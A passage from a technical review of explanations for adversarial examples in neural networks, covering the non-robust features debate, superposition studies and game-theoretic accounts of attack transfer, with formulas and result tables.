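In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues narrowed their claim. They said that fixing bugs would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples, because useful non-robust features would remain. They had not meant that adversarial examples can never be bugs, or that the data alone cause them.

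Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make adversarial examples without such features. The attack minimises the sum of two losses:

L(f, x, target class) + average of L(fᵢ, x, true class)

Here f is the network under attack, and the fᵢ are ten more networks of the same design with different random starting weights. The attack searches for a perturbation that fools f while the other ten still assign high probability to the true class. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment with the resulting perturbed inputs.

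| Attack | Fools f | Fools a newly trained network | New training: correct answers | New training: shifted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples hardly transferred, and a network trained on them learned almost nothing about the true classes. Engstrom and colleagues accepted them as bugs, but pointed out that they strengthen the link between features and transfer, since the two disappeared together. Besides removing features, the attack may also add faint features of the true class to hide the rest, because the second term of its loss rewards perturbations that make the other ten networks more certain of that class.

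The replies also cited the fixed-label results as a sign that networks rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones. Nakkiran's figures support this less clearly, because with the ordinary L-infinity attack, the new network gave the shifted answer more often than the correct one. Which kind of feature the network relies on more therefore depends on the attack.

Nakkiran also built a task in which bugs arise without any fragile pattern in the data. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But when a network trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, which suggests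 that fitting the wrong labels caused the vulnerability.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the perturbations also carry faint traces of robust features. Goh trained a new linear classifier on only ten features, all taken from a robust linear classifier. It reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the random-label set, but only 6.8% when trained on the fixed-label set. Robust features therefore explain some of the random-label result, and possibly more than this simple classifier could detect. They do not explain the fixed-label result, because in that set they point to the wrong class.

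Wallace objected that the perturbations were unnecessary. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes, used it to relabel the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it mislabelled. A new network trained on these unaltered images with their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the test set. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, and a new network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91% of real digits. Wallace concluded that wrong labels from a trained network contain information about that network, so a new network trained on them can partly reconstruct it. This is a form of distillation, in which one network is trained to copy another.

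Engstrom and colleagues replied that the student must be learning the same features, as they had hypothesized, and could not be copying weights, because the experiment also worked when the two networks had different designs. They added that Nakkiran's examples also have labels from a trained network, yet a student trained on them learns almost nothing about the true classes. Distillation alone therefore does not predict which mislabelled images will be informative. However, Wallace's results show that a network can learn from wrong labels on unperturbed images, so such learning is not by itself a sign of non-robust features.

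### Are the features useful under other training methods?

So far, every test of usefulness involved training with labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argued that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn without labels. They tried three such methods: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They trained a network with one of these methods on the robust or the non-robust set, then fitted a linear classifier to its internal representation.

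Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same training method reached with natural images, and took the lowest ratio across the four methods, including training with labels. On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust ones 0.307. Adversarial examples also transferred well between model designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. They therefore call non-robust features shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

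The design of the experiment may account for part of the low score. A picture of a truck in the non-robust set still looks like a truck, although its label is "frog". Training without labels strongly favors representing the truck over a faint pattern, so a linear classifier cannot then recover the label "frog". This shows that a network is unlikely to learn the non-robust features without labels, but not that those features fail to predict labels.

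Li and colleagues also attacked networks trained on a robust set with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Robust accuracy was only 12.37% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. That budget allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.87, well above the L2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5 in the original tests. At an L2 budget of 0.5, they measured about 19%, close to the original 22%. Training on the robust set therefore provides some robustness, but far less than adversarial training.

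### Experiments from 2026

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the wrong-label experiments and got scores of 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. When they used Nakkiran's kind of adversarial example instead, the scores fell to 11.3% and 7.8%.

They then estimated how common the two kinds of adversarial example are. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies from different random starts and measured how much the perturbation changed the copies' average output. They divided this change by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the output changes about as much as it would if the image really belonged to the other class, and a value near 0 means it barely changes. The table gives the share of successful CIFAR-10 attacks with a value below 0.10, which the researchers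 regard as bugs.

| L-infinity budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, almost every attack on the ordinary network also affected its copies. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time after small random crops, rotations and colour changes, while 86% of Nakkiran's examples went back to the original label.

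Crawford and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that small changes to its parameters barely raise the loss. At 1/255, it cut the share of bugs from 64% to 28%. But the average perturbation needed to change the features that the copies share stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. A method can evidently remove many bugs while leaving the non-robust features as fragile as before.

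Their measure identifies data features by whether examples transfer between copies, so it cannot also be evidence that data features cause transfer. A low value also does not prove that an example is a bug. Some of the "bugs" at 1/255 may be features that the attacker has changed only slightly, since Szegedy and colleagues' smallest perturbations also transferred much better when enlarged.

Crawford and colleagues use the same measure to explain why the robust sets are weak. At 8/255, their network trained on such a set had a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Only about 10% of the successful attacks on it looked like bugs. They conclude that the network had learned non-robust features again, because robust features contain smaller fragile patterns and a training set cannot prevent a network from using those patterns.

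Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-label experiment on five medical image datasets. Networks trained only on the perturbed, relabelled images did better than chance on all five. They scored 59% on tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing, and 82% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the targets were random, Goh's objection applies here too, and robust features may account for part of these scores.

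The same study shows that using all the features, as ordinary networks do, can raise accuracy on unaltered images and lower it on altered ones. On the unaltered tissue slides, an ordinary network reached 88.6% and an adversarially trained one 76.1%. When Mouton and colleagues altered the test images, for example by blurring them or adding noise, the ordinary network reached 24.9% and the adversarially trained one 45.8%. The adversarially trained networks did better on altered images in four of the five datasets.

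### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues use an artificial task with one strong feature and many weak ones to show how such a trade-off can arise. The label y is +1 or −1. The strong feature equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 2η, or 0.06, moves the mean to −0.03y. The same rule is then right only 0.1% of the time, although each shift is small compared with the feature's natural variation.

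No cleverer classifier can avoid the problem. Among 10,000 inputs, the strong feature is misleading for about 500. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 100 errors, so it must get at least 400 of those 500 right by following the weak features against the strong one. Now the attacker reverses the weak features of the other 9,500 inputs. Each of these becomes indistinguishable from a clean input of the opposite class with a misleading strong feature, and the classifier again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time. It therefore gets at most 1,900 inputs right, or 19%. In general, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most:

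δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy, and Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training finds it. Adversarial examples should also transfer in their task, because every classifier with more than 95% clean accuracy has to use the weak features, and the same shift reverses them.

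A calculation with normal distributions, which Ilyas and colleagues also used in their theory, connects this to geometry. Suppose two classes have their centres at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with a standard deviation of 1 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. Either direction alone gives 84% accuracy. The best classifier uses both and reaches 92%, but it puts ten times as much weight on the narrow direction. This reduces the distance from a class centre to the boundary to 0.2, compared with 1 when the classifier uses only the first direction. The boundary tilts because the narrow direction is informative, and this happens without overfitting.

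Non-robust features do not always force a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues describe another artificial task in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training still produces a fragile classifier on this task, and only adversarial training finds the robust one.

### How much data robustness needs

If robust training throws away some of the useful features, the network learns less from each image and should need more images. Schmidt and colleagues had proved a result of this kind in 2018. In their model, each class is a normal distribution in d dimensions. A linear classifier needs only a constant number of examples to be accurate, but it needs a number proportional to √d to be equally robust.

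A simplified calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each averaging +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 5. A classifier that uses one training example as its weights is already more than 99.9% accurate, because the errors in its weights mostly cancel on a clean image. An attacker chooses the sign of each pixel's change so that the errors add up instead, and a change of 0.5 per pixel shifts the score by about 20,000, twice the typical score. Averaging 25 examples cuts the noise in each weight from 5 to 1. The same attack then shifts the score by only about 5,800, too little to change most labels.

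If the image has 16 times as many dimensions and the noise doubles, one example still gives the same clean accuracy, but the attacker's advantage returns. Reducing the noise in each weight to 1 again takes 100 examples, four times as many as before.

Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed this result and 56 other papers on how training data affect robustness, selected from 3,089 candidates. The gap between accurate and robust learning depends heavily on the data. Schmidt and colleagues found that it disappears for nonlinear classifiers when each pixel is essentially on or off, which may be why the nearly black-and-white digits of MNIST need fewer examples than CIFAR-10. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that it also disappears for linear classifiers when the classes are much further apart than an attacker can shift an input.

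The review sorts its findings by eight properties of data, including the number of examples. Robustness is higher when the data has fewer dimensions, each class is densely packed, the classes are far apart and the labels are correct. More detailed labels, such as "cat" and "dog" instead of "animal", may also help because the images in each class then have more in common. In images, a mix of coarse and fine detail helps keep a network from depending on only one kind.

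Xiong and colleagues warn that most of the proofs concern very simple artificial data and most of the experiments use images. Researchers also tend to study one property at a time, although the properties affect each other. For instance, removing dimensions can also remove the differences that separate two classes.

A shortage of data and non-robust features are different but compatible explanations. According to Ilyas and colleagues, the adversarial examples in Schmidt and colleagues' model could not serve as training examples of the wrong class, so a shortage of data alone would not explain the results of the wrong-label experiments.

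### What counts as a feature, and why networks learn it

The formal definition of a non-robust feature covers more than its inventors intended. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one also meets the definition. Suppose r always equals the label, and n is unrelated to the label but easy for an attacker to move by 3. Their sum r + n predicts the label on clean images and predicts the wrong label under attack, although everything useful in it comes from r. In the fixed-label experiment, an attacker could reverse only n, while r would still indicate the original class, so a network trained on such mixtures should fail on clean images. The networks did not fail, so the experiment detects something narrower than the definition describes, and nobody in the exchange had a definition that captures it.

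Nakkiran objected more fundamentally that every dataset has non-robust features under this definition. For any robust feature, there is another function that matches it on all natural images but changes abruptly close to them. Both functions fit the data equally well, so whether a network learns the stable or the fragile one depends on the network and its training. This weakens the claim that the fragility comes from the data.

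Non-robust features are also hard to identify in real images. Goh looked for one among the main directions in which CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs vary. The less robust directions were also less useful. A clearly useful but fragile feature appeared only after Goh added many weak features together, much as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. If real non-robust features are sums of this kind, there may be no single pattern to find.

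The reward for accuracy explains why a network would use a faint pattern once it finds one, but not why it finds that pattern instead of a more robust one. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledged that only certain network designs may be able to learn some non-robust features. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that the training objective matters as well. Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to the network itself. Salvatore and colleagues point to the enormous regions that it assigns to each class, and Gorton and Lewis to superposition, the overlap between the features it stores. Daniely and Mehalel proved that untrained networks can also have adversarial examples, so the training data cannot explain every case.

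## Overlapping features inside the network

The superposition explanation concerns how a network stores features, while the experiments on non-robust features concern patterns in the data. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and changing one also changes the values the network computes for the others.

### Three features in two dimensions

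A layer of a network turns each input into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers who study superposition usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space. A layer with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can store three features by spreading them 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

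If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer stores the sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. The next layer reads a feature by measuring how far this sum extends along the feature's direction. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so the reading of the first feature is:

r₁ = a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃

Suppose only the second feature is present, with a strength of 1. The three readings are then −0.5, 1 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so the network recovers all three strengths exactly. This works well if the features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any one input. But if the first two features are both present at strength 1, each gives a reading of only 0.5.

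An attacker can exploit the overlap. Suppose the network detects the first feature whenever its reading exceeds 0.5, and an input has strengths of 0.6, 0 and 0. The attacker can change each strength by 0.06. Weakening the first feature lowers its reading to 0.54, which is still above the threshold. Strengthening the other two lowers the reading by another 0.03 each, to 0.48, so the network misses the feature even though its true strength is still 0.54. The overlap doubles the effect of the attack. With 99 other features that each overlap with the first by 0.2, the effect would be about 21 times as large as without overlap. The small changes add up as they do in the linearity hypothesis, with the overlaps acting as the weights.

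Overlap can be harmless. If this network only had to name the strongest of its three features, it would always be right, because r₁ − r₂ = 1.5(a₁ − a₂). With four features spaced at 90 degrees, r₁ − r₂ = a₁ − a₂ − a₃ + a₄, so the third and fourth features interfere with the comparison of the first two.

### Evidence from toy models

*Trust but Verify* (2019) attributed adversarial examples to "feature compression". A classifier for handwritten digits reduces 784 pixel values to ten scores, and a small change to the pixels can move the scores into a different region. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) connected vulnerability to the overlap between features. They trained a small network to squeeze a list of features through a narrower layer and reconstruct it. As they made the features sparser, the network stored more of them and became more than three times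 as vulnerable to perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. More data would not necessarily help, since the best network for sparse data still uses superposition. They hesitated to say how much this matters in practice.

Gorton and Lewis went further and argued that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. The first of their four lines of evidence is theoretical and lists six known facts that superposition could explain, including transfer. For instance, perturbations would look like noise because they activate many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. Adversarial training would lower accuracy because a network can store fewer features without superposition.

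Gorton and Lewis's second and third lines of evidence come from toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, where researchers can measure superposition directly as the number of features per dimension. For the second, they varied the amount of superposition by training 30 networks on data of different sparsity, and the networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable. This correlation was about 0.99 with Elhage and colleagues' attack. With a gradient attack, vulnerability dipped in networks whose features formed opposite pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs under attack, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect, not create it.

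For the third line of evidence, they worked in the other direction, changing robustness through adversarial training and measuring superposition. The adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per dimension at the same sparsity. In one pair of networks they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network. However, the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

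In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) repeated this experiment and asked which features adversarial training removes. In one version, 30 features had strengths of up to 6 and the other 70 had strengths of up to 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested, while the ordinary network kept all 100 at the two highest levels. Elimadi regards the weak features as non-robust and concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding them. But the experiment's design made this result hard to avoid. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or about 1.3 when 80% of the features are absent, so an attacker could change a weak feature by more than six times its maximum strength.

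### Measuring superposition in real networks

The fourth line of evidence comes from ResNet18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activity from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, and reasoned that more superposition would increase the reconstruction error. Among ResNet18 networks adversarially trained with L2 budgets from 0 to 5, the more robust ones had lower reconstruction errors. As in the third line of evidence, the researchers changed robustness and measured superposition. They could not change superposition in ResNet18, so they could not test whether it makes that network vulnerable.

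They also counted the dictionary entries active in the last stage of the network. Clean images activated 126 on average, and images altered by projected gradient descent activated 351, which fits an attack on many overlapping features. But images altered by the fast gradient sign method activated only 128.

The result was similar but weaker in a language model. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, further trained two copies of GPT-2 Small, one normally and one adversarially. The autoencoder's error was 2.65% lower for the adversarially trained copy, and 26% fewer dictionary entries were active on a test of grammar.

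Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different proxy and found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. They calculated each dictionary entry's share p of the total activity, then an effective number of features:

F = e^H, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Ten equally active entries give an F of 10, and one dominant entry gives an F close to 1. On simple image tasks with two classes, adversarial training increased F by up to 100%. With ten classes, it lowered F by up to 60%. Wide networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the late layers gained up to four times as many.

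Bereska and colleagues conclude that robustness does not always require less superposition. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, but an increase in F does not by itself mean that features outnumber neurons. Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 result could still fit the pattern, since distinguishing ImageNet's 1,000 classes is hard for a network of that size. Both proxies also depend on how well an autoencoder recovers a network's features.

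### A task with known features

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided this problem by studying directions they could read from a network's weights. They invented a task in which each class has its own inputs and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest total, so they could recompute the correct label after every attack. Their network compresses the inputs into m dimensions and calculates a score for each of k classes. If k is larger than m, the class directions have to overlap.

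To change the answer from class s to class t, the best perturbation changes input i in proportion to:

vᵢ · (wₜ − wₛ)

Here vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores the input, and wₜ and wₛ are the directions along which it reads the two classes. If a third class overlaps with the difference between wₜ and wₛ, the attack changes that class's inputs too. The perturbations that gradient attacks found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those the formula predicts, where 1 is a perfect match.

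The match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, so a gradient attack should follow it whether or not the classes overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

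The experiments that varied the amount of overlap are more convincing. When each class had its own dimension, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The table gives robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.2.

| Dimensions | One class per dimension | Two classes per dimension | Three classes per dimension | Four classes per dimension |
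|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes makes the task harder even without overlap, which may explain part of the fall along each row. But one extra class is not enough to explain the difference between 92.0% for five classes in five dimensions and 31.0% for six classes in two dimensions.

The same task helps explain why attacks transfer. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starts arranged their class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When each class tended to occur together with one other, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, apart from a rotation, and 98% transferred. A rotation doesn't change the best perturbation because it preserves the angles between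 directions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that models trained on similar data share adversarial examples because they develop similar patterns of overlap.

### Overlap in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of vision transformers, a common type of image classifier. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation changed each class's score, and compared this with how much that class overlapped with the move from the true class to the wrong one. They left out those two classes because the attack affects them by design. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, with accuracy under attack measured at an L-infinity budget of 2/255.

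| Dimensions for ten classes | Average overlap | Correlation with the attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation followed the same trend on three other datasets and in two other network designs. The trend also appeared without a narrow layer. A strong penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions that a vision transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because each class score is a linear function of the same few numbers, but the pattern of overlap still predicts which other classes an attack disturbs.

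It does not predict how often attacks succeed. Stevinson and colleagues argue that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity, because accuracy under attack stayed nearly constant while accuracy on clean, blurred and noisy images rose. But the same figures also limit their explanation, since average overlap fell by four fifths and accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. Giving every class its own dimension eliminated adversarial examples in the artificial task, but here the network still misclassified 86% of the attacked images. Overlap in earlier layers may cause the remaining errors, but the experiment did not control it.

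The evidence on transfer is also weaker for real images, because Stevinson and colleagues measured transfer only in the artificial task. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts arranged their classes similarly, but this similarity disappeared when the researchers started with a vision transformer already trained on 14 million other images. That network classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly and spaced the classes about equally, in a random order. If shared overlap among classes were the main cause of transfer, adversarial examples should transfer poorly between such networks.

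### How much superposition explains

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. Simpler classifiers can be vulnerable without it. The logistic regression model that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked uses a single direction to tell 3s from 7s, so no second direction can overlap with it, yet the model misclassified 99% of the perturbed digits.

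Researchers do not know how much of the vulnerability of large networks comes from superposition. To find out, they would need to reduce the overlap between a network's features without changing its size or training data, and then attack it. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes a way to make features in language models more nearly orthogonal but leaves open whether this would reduce adversarial vulnerability.

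Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that controlled examples link overlapping directions to vulnerability, but that it remains unresolved how common the mechanism is in deep networks. They discuss this explanation in a survey of superposition, not of adversarial examples.

### Superposition and non-robust features

Superposition and non-robust features could both contribute to the same adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to a pattern in the data that a small perturbation can reverse, while Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to how the network stores the feature. In Stevinson and colleagues' account, the same feature can be robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that decide the label, and fragile if it overlaps with them. A wider layer might therefore protect a feature that is fragile because of overlap, but it would not strengthen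 a faint pattern in the image.

The wrong-label experiments are difficult for superposition to explain. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from adversarial perturbations because they contain overlapping combinations of useful features. But their explanation of why the perturbations look like noise assumes that these features are unrelated to the target class, and learning unrelated features should not help a network recognise real deer. Elhage and colleagues found that networks place correlated features side by side when they lack room to store them at right angles. This could resolve the problem, because the features that raise the score for "deer" would then include some that often occur in pictures of deer.

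## Game-theoretic explanations

Researchers have applied game theory to adversarial examples in two unrelated ways. In one, the players are the perturbed regions of an image, which form a team. In the other, they are an attacker and a defender. Only the first has led to a hypothesis about transfer.

### Dividing up the effect of a perturbation

Suppose an attacker perturbs two regions of a picture. Perturbing only the first raises the loss by 2, perturbing only the second raises it by 3, and perturbing both raises it by 7. The interaction between the regions is the joint effect minus the two separate effects, or 7 − 2 − 3 = 2. If the joint effect were 4, the interaction would be −1, because the two changes would partly cancel.

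The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper on dividing a team's winnings fairly, splits the total of 7 between the regions. It is the average of what a region adds over every order in which the regions could join the team. The first region adds 2 if it joins first and 7 − 3 = 4 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 3. The second region adds 3 or 5, so its value is 4. In general, if v(S) is the payoff to a team S drawn from n players, the value of player i is:

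φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all teams S without i

With more than two regions, the interaction between i and j also depends on which other regions the attacker perturbs. For a set S of other regions, it is:

Δ(i, j, S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The overall interaction is the average of this quantity over all sets S, with equal weight for each size of set. Suppose perturbing a third region raises the loss by 1 on its own, by 3 together with the first region and by 4 together with the second, while perturbing all three raises it by 12. With the third region perturbed, the interaction between the first two is 12 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 6. Without it, the interaction is still 2, so the average is 4. The order of an interaction is the number of other perturbed regions, so the interaction here is 2 at order 0 and 6 at order 1.

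If the payoff is the score of a linear classifier, each region's effect does not depend on the other regions, so every interaction is zero. Goodfellow and colleagues showed with handwritten digits that linear classifiers can still have adversarial examples. Adversarial examples can therefore exist without interactions.

### Interactions and transfer

Wang, Ren and colleagues proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) that perturbations with larger interactions transfer less. They built on Xie and colleagues' finding that attacks with many small steps overfit to the source model and transfer worse than single-step attacks. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that many-step attacks also produce larger interactions on average.

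A small example shows why. Suppose changing two regions by a and b raises the loss by 2a + b + ab, so their interaction is ab. At the start, the gradient is (2, 1), so a single step of size 1 gives a = 2 and b = 1, with an interaction of 2. An attacker who instead takes two steps of size 0.5 first reaches a = 1 and b = 0.5. The gradient there is (2.5, 2), larger than at the start because each change makes the other more effective, and the second step ends at a = 2.25 and b = 1.5. The interaction is then about 3.4. Part of the increase comes from the larger perturbation, but the interaction is still about 2.3 when the perturbation is scaled down to the length of the single-step one.

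The general proof uses an approximation in which the interaction between regions i and j is:

I(i, j) ≈ dᵢ · Hᵢⱼ · dⱼ

Here dᵢ and dⱼ are the perturbations of the two regions, and Hᵢⱼ measures how much changing one region alters the gradient for the other. Wang and colleagues left out two operations that real attacks use, rescaling the gradient and clipping the perturbation to the budget. They also assumed that the entries of H are small, and checked this on three CIFAR-10 networks. Separate measurements on ImageNet photographs, with perturbations of equal size, agreed with the proof.

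The proof compares two kinds of attack on one network, so it does not establish anything about transfer. Wang and colleagues studied transfer through experiments. They made perturbations of a fixed L2 norm on two ResNets and two DenseNets, both common image classifier designs, and tested them on networks of the other design. Across attack settings, larger average interactions correlated with weaker effects on the target network. Each data point was an average over all the test images, so the correlation describes differences in transfer between settings rather than between individual images.

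They also measured interactions for two attacks that other researchers had designed to transfer well. The skip gradient method gives more weight to the gradient that passes through a network's skip connections, and the variance-reduced attack averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Each cell in the table gives the average interaction, followed by the share of attacks that fooled Inception-v4, another ImageNet classifier.

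| Source model | Projected gradient descent | Skip gradient method | Variance-reduced attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.422; 24.2% | −0.012; 59.6% | 0.097; 58.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.926; 27.7% | 0.037; 60.5% | 0.270; 62.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.909; 38.3% | 0.395; 62.8% | 0.242; 79.0% |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.784; 37.6% | 0.308; 71.9% | 0.137; 76.3% |

For three of the four source models, the attack with the lower interaction transferred better, and ResNet-152 was a narrow exception. But the pattern does not hold across source models. With projected gradient descent, ResNet-34 had the smallest interactions and the worst transfer. The average interaction may therefore help an attacker choose between methods, but it is a poor guide to choosing a source model.

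### Penalising interactions

A correlation could have many causes, so Wang and colleagues also reduced the interactions directly. They changed the attacker's problem to:

maximise loss − λ · (average interaction)

The weight λ was 1 for ResNets and 2 for other source models. Both versions of the attack ran for 100 steps on ImageNet photographs with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The table shows how often the target misclassified the resulting images.

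| Source model | Target model | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 17.9% | 30.1% |
| ResNet-34 | VGG-16 | 66.6% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-34 | Inception-v4 | 24.2% | 54.2% |
| DenseNet-201 | Inception-v4 | 37.6% | 63.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Three Inception-v3 networks, adversarially trained | 9.8% | 29.8% |
| ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 together | DenseNet-201 | 96.8% | 94.0% |

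The penalty raised transfer most where it was weak, and slightly reduced it in the last case, where nearly every attack already succeeded. The same research group later repeated the main experiment three times with 1,000 photographs. Transfer from DenseNet-201 to Inception-v4 rose from 36.5% to 63.7%, and the results varied by less than a percentage point.

This is much stronger evidence than the correlation, but the penalty may do more than make an attack less specific to its source network. Wang and colleagues also minimised interactions without trying to raise the loss, and found that the perturbations still fooled other networks moderately often. They suggest that such perturbations damage the patterns a network uses to recognise the image. This damage could account for some of the improvement in transfer.

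Interactions are also hard to separate from curvature. The sum of dᵢ · Hᵢⱼ · dⱼ over all pairs, including each region's effect on itself, is the curvature of the loss along the perturbation. An attacker who penalises interactions is therefore also looking for a direction in which the loss curves less. Attacks that aim for flat regions of the loss also transfer well, so low interaction and low curvature may be nearly the same property.

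### One mechanism for twelve methods

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended the hypothesis to twelve ways of improving transfer. Some change the gradient, for example by adding momentum from earlier steps or by ignoring the network's nonlinear units when computing it. Others target the features in a middle layer, look for flat regions of the loss, or use an adversarially trained source model. Zhang and colleagues argue that all twelve reduce interactions and that this is the essential reason they work.

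The strength of the argument varies by method. For momentum, they prove the result for a modified version of the attack, and for two other methods the proof covers only classifiers with two classes. For a method that retrains the last layers of the network, they argue only that smaller interactions are "very likely", because a shallow network is usually closer to linear. Their table of earlier methods has three entries that are not among the twelve. Two of these shift or resize the image at random, which is one of the most common ways to improve transfer.

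All the proofs assume that the perturbation does not significantly change which units are active. In a ReLU network with a fixed set of active units, the class scores are linear functions of the image, so the regions do not interact in their effect on the scores. The interactions in these proofs must therefore come from the formula that turns scores into a loss.

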